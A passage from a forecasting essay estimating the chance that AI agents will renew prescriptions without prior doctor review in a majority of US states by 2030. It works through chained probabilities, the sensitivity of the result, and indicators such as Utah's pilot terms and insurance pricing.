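| Agents renew prescriptions without prior review in at least one state by the end of 2027 | 0.7 | Carmakers met both dates they set after approval, which the correction for small samples turns into 75%; lowered because Utah's medical board objects |
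| At least five states by the end of 2028 | 0.3 | Software spreads easily, but each state needs a legal route and a willing company |
| At least 26 states by the end of 2030 | 0.15 | Doubling twice from five gives only 20 |

The product is 0.0315, or about 3 per cent. Congress could also pass a law that overrides state limits on prescribing. If that has a 3 per cent chance, the total is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0315, or about 6 per cent.

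That number depends heavily on its inputs. If the three chances were 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3 and the federal route had a 5 per cent chance, the result would be 17 per cent. With 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05, and a 1 per cent chance for the federal route, it would be just over 1 per cent. The calculation supports "unlikely by 2030" more strongly than it supports any particular figure.

A full distribution would also cover the outcomes short of a majority. One that fits the 6 per cent is:

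| States on 31 December 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 to 4 | 42% |
| 5 to 12 | 22% |
| 13 to 25 | 10% |
| 26 or more | 6% |

Someone who cares about the future of medicine may learn more from whether the number of states is zero or ten than from whether it passes 26.

### Signs to track before 2030

The conditions attached to an approval show how much work the agent may do. Utah's programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* says the agent may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change treatment plans. Adding drugs to the list would expand the agent's permitted use, much as raising Drive Pilot's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h expanded that system's. Some new conditions would reduce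 use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record, which could exclude patients whose records the company can't reach.

Insurance terms are useful because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. A policy that excludes renewals no doctor has reviewed would be a bad sign. The price would also give some indication of the error rate the insurer expects. For example, an insurer that charged 50 cents per renewal, expected to pay out half of that, and put the average claim at $250,000 would be expecting one claim per million renewals.

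A forecast should compare the price of the unchecked service with that of the supervised one, since BMW's supervised system cost about a quarter as much as its Level 3 option. For prescriptions, the possible saving is the doctor's time. If a doctor takes two minutes to approve a renewal and costs $150 an hour, removing the doctor saves $5. The unchecked service would be cheaper only if insurance for each renewal cost less than $5.

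The renewal or withdrawal of an agreement is the easiest sign to put a date on. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* describes a 12-month agreement announced in January 2026, so a decision should come around January 2027. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state's programme allows such agreements to last one to three years, so an extension is possible.

Suppose Utah has a 95 per cent chance of extending the agreement if 26 states eventually follow, and a 70 per cent chance if they don't. An extension would then raise the 6 per cent forecast to only 8 per cent, because it was likely either way, while a lapse would lower the forecast to about 1 per cent. Forecasters should also be wary of new announcements that something will happen soon. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would happen within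 three months almost always resolved to "no".

A single result can't show whether 6 per cent was a good forecast, because events correctly judged unlikely sometimes happen. A forecaster could write 20 similar questions on different fields, such as tax returns, insurance claims and eye tests, and give each a probability. If every forecast were 6 per cent, about one of the 20 events should happen. If four or more happened, that would suggest that the forecasts were too low, or that one common cause, such as a new federal law, had settled several questions at once.
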